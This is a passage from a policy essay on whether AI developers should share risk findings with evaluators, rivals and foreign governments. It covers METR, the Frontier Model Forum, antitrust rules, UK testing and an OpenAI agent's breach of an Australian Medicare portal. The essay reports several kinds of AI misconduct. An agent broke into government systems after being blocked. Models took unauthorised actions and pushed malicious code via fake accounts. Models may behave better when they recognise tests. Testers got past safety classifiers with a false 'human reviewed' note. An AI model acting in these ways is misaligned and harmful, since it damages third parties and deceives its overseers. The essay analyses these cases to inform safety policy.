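An evaluator's record and interests then become more important. METR agreed with Anthropic in both May and November 2025 that risk was low, so a sceptic might wonder what it would take for METR to disagree. Its rejection of Anthropic's argument in May is some evidence that it is willing to. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help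 people decide how far to trust METR, but they can't replace the missing evidence.

These rights are worth little if the developer can veto the whole review. An evaluator should first refuse to give the developer that veto, then ask to publish a rough version of any evidence the developer redacts. In November, for instance, METR could have reported how many of the hidden measures suggested a rate above twice the old one and how many suggested a lower rate. This would probably have told competitors very little about Anthropic's methods, but it would have shown the public whether the hidden evidence mostly agreed.

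## Should competing AI developers see it?

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November because it might have helped other developers move faster. But competitors have a strong claim to some parts of the full version. They train similar models, so they may have the same problem a disclosure describes, and they can start fixing it as soon as they learn of it.

### When a rival needs the warning

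In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside company, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Irregular described this as the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If Anthropic found its own problem before Meta ran the test, a private warning might have prevented the break-in.

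A rival's results can also help a developer interpret its own. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A developer that knew only about Sol's two actions might have dismissed them as flukes.

Competitors can respond to a warning directly by running the same test on their own models, retraining their filters or postponing a release. A regulator has to persuade or order a developer to do these things.

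### The reciprocity rule

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers that contribute their own. Participants would learn about each other's risks, near misses and safeguards, but not how their rivals develop models. An incident report would therefore describe the hazardous use but not how the developer built the model.

The reciprocity rule is meant to stop free-riding. Suppose a developer loses 3 units through legal work and commercial exposure by taking part, and other developers' warnings are worth 5 units to it. If everyone gets the warnings anyway, the developer saves 3 units by contributing nothing. Under the rule, it gets the warnings only if it contributes, so it joins for a net gain of 2 units rather than stay out and gain nothing.

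However, the most advanced developer may already know most of what the others could tell it. If their warnings are worth only 2 units to that developer, joining would leave it 1 unit worse off, and the group would lose its best-informed contributor. Kolt and colleagues suggest a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. The bond gives members a reason to keep contributing, but it doesn't give a reluctant leading developer a reason to join, so a government may have to make participation compulsory.

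Kolt and colleagues would also let developers report embarrassing findings to each other anonymously, though they admit that readers may guess the source from the tests described. In a group of six developers, each recipient would have only five possible sources to consider. Governments with good security would receive the reports with the developers' names included.

Another weakness is that a developer could qualify by contributing trivial findings. The group would need a minimum standard, which should accept negative results. A report that another member's attack failed on a developer's own model is useful to the others, and even a small company can contribute one.

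### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main arrangement of this kind is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three types of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
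- "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons or hacking and the ability to act autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. They can use it to strengthen their safeguards or plan for incidents, for example, but not to improve their products.

In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used their information-sharing arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

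The update doesn't give the number of warnings shared or an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders have to take the Forum's word that the exchange works. It also describes members sharing particular findings, not whole risk reports. Neither account mentions a reciprocity rule, so a member that contributes very little may receive as much as the others.

Companies mostly promise less in their own safety frameworks. The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their commitments to share information with peers and governments. Anthropic and G42 received 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. DeepMind lost marks because it listed what it would share but was vague about who would receive it.

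These scores measure written promises, which can differ a lot from practice. OpenAI scored 10% although it had signed the Forum's agreement, while G42, which isn't a member, scored 90%. The study also gave a single score for sharing with peers and governments, so a company could have earned most of its marks for promises to governments.

### How a warning can help a rival compete

Competitors can learn from a risk finding that something is possible, so they don't have to wonder whether it is worth trying. If the finding also describes how the developer got the result, competitors can copy the method.

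Evidence that one company is speeding up may make others hurry too. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that sees a rival move more computing power into internal AI research and feels compelled to do the same, but they consider the risk of a race minimal overall. Secrecy can also encourage a race, because a company that doesn't know how fast its rival is moving may assume the worst.

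Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may use a competitor's weak practices to argue that its own are good enough. This worry is realistic because, according to the December 2025 study, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Full risk reports would give every developer better evidence for such arguments. Sharing only the flaw and the repair, without describing the competitor's overall standards, would mostly avoid this.

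### Can risk information be separated from trade secrets?

Kolt and colleagues' rule depends on separating information about risks from information about development. This is hard to do with findings about how much AI is speeding up research. Suppose a developer discovers that improvements in algorithms, which used to halve the computing power needed for a given result every twelve months, now do so every six. Its report explains the change and what is limiting further progress.

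| Part of the invented finding | Why a rival's safety team needs it | What the rival's other researchers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve twice as fast as before | New safeguards may have to be ready in half the time | A reason to speed up |
| AI agents run small training experiments overnight, unsupervised | It shows where a misbehaving model could tamper with research | A way of working to copy |
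| The main bottleneck is a shortage of chips for medium-sized experiments | It helps to predict whether research will accelerate further | Advice on what to buy first |

The information in every row is both a warning and a trade secret. Redacting the most sensitive number may not help, because a rival may be able to calculate it from other figures. If the developer reveals that its effective compute grew eightfold in a year, and a rival works out from the size of the developer's data centres that its actual computing power doubled, the rival can infer that better algorithms contributed the remaining fourfold increase. This is equivalent to halving the computing power needed for the same result every six months.

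The developer could still share the consequences for safety. It might warn rivals that its monitoring missed mistakes by agents working overnight, and describe the repair, without explaining what the experiments were for. It could give the acceleration as a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5 times. Once an overall estimate is public, as METR's has been since November, there is no point in hiding it from rivals' safety teams. The developer still has reason to protect the details of methods and bottlenecks.

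Limits on use, like the Forum's, offer only partial protection here, because an engineer who reads about the overnight agents can't forget them when planning the next project. Such material should go to a few named people in a rival's safety or security team who don't also decide how the rival trains its models.

### The antitrust question

Agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny because companies can use them to raise prices or restrict what they sell. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to do either. Telling the rival when a model will come out is riskier, and so is agreeing that neither company will release one until both have fixed a flaw. A full risk report could easily contain both a jailbreak and a release date.

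Companies have little official guidance on what they may share. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the US government had withdrawn its 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Lawfare, a legal affairs website, argued that even the perception of a risk can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics cited a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models. Antitrust worries may have contributed to that limit and so delayed any warning until customers were already using the models.

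Antitrust fears haven't stopped the largest companies from cooperating. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a report that the three had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption. A company with a large legal department can take that position more comfortably than a start-up can.

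In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to reduce the uncertainty. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the bill would create an "affirmative defense" for developers that collaborate in good faith and only to address a covered AI security risk. A developer would still have to prove in court that it met those conditions. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June had similar limits. It would require recipients to use the information for AI security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

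These conditions are good because they would protect a warning about a jailbreak but not a price-fixing deal presented as safety work. But the range of risks covered may be too narrow. Kitson describes an exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. If that list is complete, a developer that discovered its model had sabotaged its own monitoring might get no protection for telling a rival.

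It is also uncertain whether Congress will pass anything soon. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Kitson thought AI legislation unlikely before 2027. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the existing legal protections for sharing information about cyber threats expire on 11 December 2026, so they could lapse before Congress creates new ones.

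### The developers left out

All six of the Forum's members are large American companies. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but smaller companies have reason to worry about being left out. In August, Nolan reported their complaints about the unpublished US framework for testing models. A source told her that only a handful of companies were present when the government discussed it.

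Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complained that the framework apparently covered only closed models. Even companies that worked with open weights didn't know whether they could submit an open-weight model. Some observers thought being left out would help open-weight developers because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

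It is too early to tell which effect will be larger. But the excluded companies can fairly complain that they had less information, whatever happens to their sales. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework, so they knew more about what the government considers dangerous than a small developer whose model might have the same capability.

The industry is also forming new groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A group led by Nvidia has announced a separate "Shared AI Findings Exchange" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). If these groups don't share warnings with each other, a developer that joined only one may miss an important warning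 from the other.

### Size, security or danger?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in 2024, required proof that a company could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work, and a commitment to fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum doesn't formally select members by size, but the funding and scale requirements make it hard for a small company to qualify.

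The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model is broader. According to its *Our mission* page, the model must outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Suppose the best year-old model scores 60 on a set of tests, and the best new one scores 85. A company's new model that scores 62 would meet the definition despite being far behind the leaders.

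The best way to decide which developers to warn about a flaw is by how dangerous their models are. A start-up with thirty employees should hear about the flaw if its model could help someone make a pathogen, while a huge company whose models can't do so doesn't need the details. How much detail the start-up gets, and where it reads it, should then depend on how good its security is. If its computers are badly protected, a neutral evaluator could run the attack on the start-up's model and report the result, so that the start-up never has to store the method.

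AI developers can require competitors to share information in return for routine disclosures, but they shouldn't require it for urgent warnings. If a developer with nothing to contribute releases a dangerous model, the public bears the harm. Software companies likewise give security updates to customers who have never reported a flaw.

Open-weight developers need warnings earlier than others do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter after release, but an open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. A warning is most useful to these developers before they release the weights, so they should get it at the same time as larger rivals.

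Representatives of existing members oversee the Forum, so companies have a say in whether their rivals join. An independent panel should handle appeals from rejected applicants, and the Forum should publish how many it turns down.

### Developers in rival states

Chinese companies are the hardest case for an American developer. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that foreign rivals could use "adversarial distillation" to speed up their own AI development. In adversarial distillation, a company trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one without the owner's permission. Meserole said this can transfer the original model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

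This is a good reason to keep training methods and detailed descriptions of safeguards from such companies. But a distilled model may also share a dangerous capability with the American original, and if its developer publishes the weights, people everywhere can use that capability. Refusing to give Chinese developers any warning would leave people everywhere at risk, including Americans.

The safest information to share with a competitor is about the competitor's own product. If an American tester finds that a Chinese open-weight model gives instructions for a weapon, the tester can tell the model's developer which category of request produces them without revealing anything about how American models work. An American developer could also share a fix that doesn't reveal the attack, or publish general advice on keeping test environments off the internet.

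Descriptions of working attacks on American models should stay out of these exchanges because, as in Microsoft's early-warning programme, an honest company may have to hand them to its government. Export controls could also apply to some technical details, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what developers may share under those controls and antitrust law. Until developers have that guidance, many will probably send nothing, even when a warning would be legal and harmless.

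## Should allied and rival governments see it?

Most frontier developers are American, but their models affect people in nearly every country, so foreign governments have reasons to want the full version too. Britain has its own testers, who can tell a developer things it doesn't know. Australia learned in 2026 that an American company's agent had broken into one of its government websites. China trains powerful models of its own, and could use an American risk report to avoid an accident or to copy a method. Some countries have more than one reason. Australia, a close US ally, also has its own AI safety institute.

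### What British testers contributed

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work with the institute and its American counterpart. Government testers attacked early versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for attempts to get dangerous help from a model. They found that material could get past the filter if it included a false note saying a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Anthropic doesn't specify which country's testers found what, so Britain's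 contribution is unclear.

Anthropic gave the testers unprotected versions of the models, the design of its safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities and the detailed rules on forbidden content. The testers could also see the classifiers' score for each attempt. According to Anthropic, the documents let them concentrate on likely weaknesses rather than search blindly.

An allied government can also disagree with the developer about what the evidence means. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in the British tests of July 2026, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

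*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 60% of the simulations as tests and behaved perfectly in those, it must have misbehaved in 75% of the others (0.4 × 75% = 30%), which is only slightly below Mythos 5's rate. The 60% is invented, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations don't predict real behaviour. Still, a second government with its own transcripts is much better placed to raise this possibility than one that has read only the developer's explanation.

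There are also decent reasons to keep even a close ally waiting. The July tests led to actions against real people and organisations. A human rejected the malicious code one agent submitted, and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment.

Britain also has commercial and intelligence interests. A group of companies including BAE Systems plans to build a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and could profit from an American developer's training methods. GCHQ, like the NSA, breaks into foreign computers and might prefer that some weaknesses stay unpatched. These interests are good reasons to withhold training methods from British officials and to keep unpatched weaknesses within the testing team, but they don't justify excluding the team.

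### The June directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls in a letter ordering the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI, the government cited national security and a disputed jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

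Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was a narrow workaround and that other companies' models had similar capabilities, according to JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington*. JBizNews disclosed that an Anthropic model helped prepare the article, so it isn't an ideal source for Anthropic's side of a dispute.

The directive cut off access to the models rather than to documents about their risks. But without the models, foreign governments could not check the claim that justified the directive. British testers could not reproduce the jailbreak or confirm that it was narrow. For the 18 days until the department lifted the controls, they had to trust either Lutnick or Anthropic. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit during this period, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

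The best defence of the order is the need for speed. If a jailbreak really had given attackers a powerful hacking tool, the US could reasonably have shut off access first and worked out exceptions later. But nationality was a poor basis for deciding who lost access, because the directive as written would have cut off a vetted British tester but not an American criminal.

RUSI expects the episode to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. If more governments follow, American risk reports will cover fewer of the models their citizens use.

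### The September hold

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first letting the UK institute test it. The company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic did not explain the decision at first. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that the company had not linked the exclusion to the institute's July findings.

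On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had tested them. The request reportedly also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Officials gave two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. They said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official also said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US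 review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The first reason supports a short head start, but the second has nothing to do with safety. The claim about policy is doubtful. Ticong points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to American organisations. Perhaps US officials had finished with Mythos 5 before the British began, but that would not explain why Anthropic had always included the institute in earlier pre-release testing.

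The hold, like the June directive, cut off access to a model. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic, so some risk information may have continued to reach British officials. But the institute could not produce its own findings before the launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards. The public could use Fable 5.1, a guarded version of the same underlying model, while British officials could not examine the less restricted version, even though they had a record of finding holes in Anthropic's safeguards.

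The US soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but added that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

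A written agreement would make Britain's access less fragile. It could, for example, give American officials ten days alone with a new model and then let the British start while the developer can still delay the launch. The EU has firmer rights because its AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under a published law. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The UK institute can't fine anyone, which may be one reason Anthropic showed it so much.

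### How allies pass on secrets

Suppose the UK institute finds that a model can break into software used by Canadian hospitals. Whether the institute can warn Canada depends partly on who supplied the information behind the finding.

Intelligence agencies use markings to control how documents are shared. The US marks some documents NOFORN, which means no foreign national may see them, and others "REL TO" followed by a list of the countries whose governments may. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", requires a recipient to ask the agency that produced the information before passing it on or reusing it in another document. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, share a great deal of intelligence on the understanding that none of them will give it to a third country without the originator's consent.

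British courts tested this rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. Judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising what US intelligence had told Britain about his treatment. The foreign secretary objected that this would break the rule and damage cooperation with the US. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because a US court had already published findings about the mistreatment. Parliament later passed a law that made similar orders much harder to obtain.

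When a government discloses information it received in confidence, the source can do little except share less in future. In May 2017 President Trump told Russian officials about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence that reportedly came from Israel, which had no court where it could bring a complaint.

These markings don't automatically apply to a developer's unclassified risk report. Cybersecurity teams use a simpler system called the Traffic Light Protocol, which a developer could apply to each finding. Red material is for the named recipients only. Amber material can go to anyone who needs it in the recipient's organisation or among its clients, green material can circulate within the wider security community, and clear material has no restrictions.

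Originator control could let an AI developer veto a warning about its own product. If the Canadian finding relied on Anthropic's confidential safeguard design, the institute might need Anthropic's permission to warn the hospitals. The agreement should therefore let a tester pass on a minimal warning when people are in danger, naming the exposed software but leaving out the method of attack. A 2015 directive similarly requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, if they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap those people, though the agencies may protect their sources.

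Testers should also keep a clean copy of their own findings. If the institute sends its result to Washington and gets it back with classified American analysis added, it can't freely share the combined document, but it can still send Canada the original.

### The Medicare portal

Australia needed only a warning from OpenAI in 2026, not a full risk report. In June, an internal OpenAI model that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After one Australian agency's website repeatedly blocked it, the model broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

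| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
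| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days, because it found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least another 29 days to send an email. Australia's government was slow too. Services Australia has a security operations centre that runs 24 hours a day, but OpenAI had emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day.

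That inbox was for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's email described how someone could run commands on the server without an account or password, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. This would have been a good message from a researcher who had noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had used the flaw to get in. After a break-in, the owner of a computer needs to preserve records and check for other damage. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

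OpenAI responded that it had notified the organisations involved and was giving them technical information (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A few days later, it apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*).

The known harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and nobody's medical records. The delay created a more serious risk, because the security hole stayed open and anyone else could have found it.

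Suppose a criminal had a 1% chance of finding the hole in any given week. Over 83 days, the chance of a second break-in would be about 11%. The last 29 days account for nearly 4 percentage points of that risk, and OpenAI could have avoided them by writing as soon as it recorded the incident. These figures are invented. The next such portal might contain patients' names.

The delay may also have left other agencies exposed. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three more government systems were potentially compromised. Traces of an intrusion are also harder to find after three months, since many systems delete old activity logs.

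The main argument against admitting exposed states is that a developer can't safely give the full version to more than 190 governments, some of which have terrible security and some of which would use an unpatched weakness against their neighbours. But Australia needed only the part about its own systems: when the agent got in, how, what it read or changed, and whether it could still get back in. Telling Australia this would have revealed almost nothing about how OpenAI trains models.

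Fear of prosecution is another reason for a company to hesitate to report an incident. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Governments could encourage earlier warnings by promising lighter penalties for companies that report promptly, while still punishing those that conceal an incident.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents at the time. The EU's rules, by contrast, set deadlines of 2 to 15 days. On 9 October a new US task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Those reports would help Australia only if the US government passed them on. Developers should have to tell the affected government directly, and every government should publish an address for reporting AI incidents and monitor it day and night.

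### Warning a rival

If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. Even in Australia, a journalist asked Albanese whether a state was behind the breach. A prompt explanation from OpenAI or Washington could stop a rival from treating an accident as an attack. The US would want the same from China if a Chinese AI agent got into an American power company.

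The case against sharing the full version with China is also strong, because Chinese companies could copy its methods and Chinese intelligence could use any unpatched weaknesses.

However, secrecy about what a model can do may not last long. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So hiding the mere fact that an American model can carry out a certain attack might gain only a few months.

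### Why a rival may not believe the warning

A warning is hard to believe when only the sender can see the evidence. In March 2024 the US warned Russia that terrorists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail intended to destabilise the country. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue. The Washington Post reported that the US had named the venue as a possible target. Yet in 2017 Putin had thanked Trump for CIA information that helped Russia prevent an attack in St Petersburg. The 2024 warning was also specific, but relations between the two countries were far worse by then.

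Bayes' rule shows how much suspicion matters. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. It assumes that the US would always send a warning if the danger were real, and would send one anyway with probability b if it were not, either by mistake or to slow a competitor down. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9b)

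Let b be the chance that a government would send the message even if there were no danger. An ally who puts b at 5% should become 69% confident that the danger is real, while a rival who reads the same message but puts b at 50% should reach only 18%. Past mistakes raise b for everyone. In February 2003, for example, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

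China has particular reason to suspect American warnings about AI, because the US restricts its access to advanced chips and wants to stay ahead. If Washington cited a classified test when asking Beijing to stop a company from releasing a model, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. The US would be just as suspicious if China made the same request.

The remedy is to share something the rival can check for itself. An American tester could send China a test to run on its own models, with the American models' scores removed. A test for a biological danger could use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. If the Chinese model passed easily, officials in Beijing would have their own evidence and would not have to trust the US. Testing a rival's open-weight model and reporting the result to its developer also works, because the developer can check the result itself.

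Safety techniques can be worth sharing too. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the idea of electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. They didn't need to explain how the American locks worked. Similarly, a developer could support its general safety advice by reporting how many accidents it would have prevented, without describing the models involved.

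### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Trump said the two countries had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Announcing a channel does not by itself establish what either country has to report or how quickly.

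The US and the Soviet Union settled some of these questions for nuclear weapons. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. From 1988 they also gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of certain ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This was enough to prevent a test from looking like an attack, and neither side had to explain how its missiles worked.

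Civilian nuclear power offers a closer parallel to the Medicare case. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days. It made a short public announcement only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, along with facts that help others protect people. It can provide some of the information in confidence.

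An AI incident agreement could copy this quite closely. It might apply when an agent has got into another country's systems, or when its developer can no longer stop it. Within 24 hours, the state would have to identify the systems affected, the time of the incident and the internet addresses the agent used. It would also have to describe how to recognise and block the agent. It could leave out the model's design, its training and any unrelated test results.

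Such a notice would be harder to check than a nuclear one. Sweden could measure fallout with its own instruments, but China can't detect that an American model has sabotaged an experiment inside an American company. China might find an intruding agent in its own logs, as Australia could have done. The channel will therefore be more credible for accidents that cross borders than for dangers that stay inside a laboratory.

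A channel is also useless if the other government doesn't answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The AI channel should connect technical staff who talk regularly about minor incidents, so that they already know each other when something serious happens.

### When exclusion is justified

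A developer or government is right to deny every foreign state a training method or a pathogen recipe that has no defensive use. It can also withhold details of an unpatched weakness until the fix is ready, provided it warns anyone already exposed. A government shouldn't qualify just because it is an ally, since its laws may let other agencies or courts obtain the document. Microsoft restricted its early warnings for companies in countries with mandatory reporting because of a similar concern.

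Excluding foreign governments undermines a disclosure most when its author wants them to act on it. Countries that supplied flu samples had little reason to accept that redacting the H5N1 papers was for their own good. Even a government that believes a warning may be unable to use it without seeing the evidence. If it learns that a model threatens water systems, but not which kind of system, it can't tell the right companies what to repair.

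In June the US wanted allies to accept that a jailbreak justified cutting off their citizens' access. It could have invited two or three British testers to reproduce the flaw on an American government computer, without letting them take a copy home. If the testers had agreed that the flaw was serious, they would probably have persuaded the French and German governments more than Lutnick's letter did. If they had found it narrow, as Anthropic maintained, the Commerce Department would have had good reason to lift the controls sooner.
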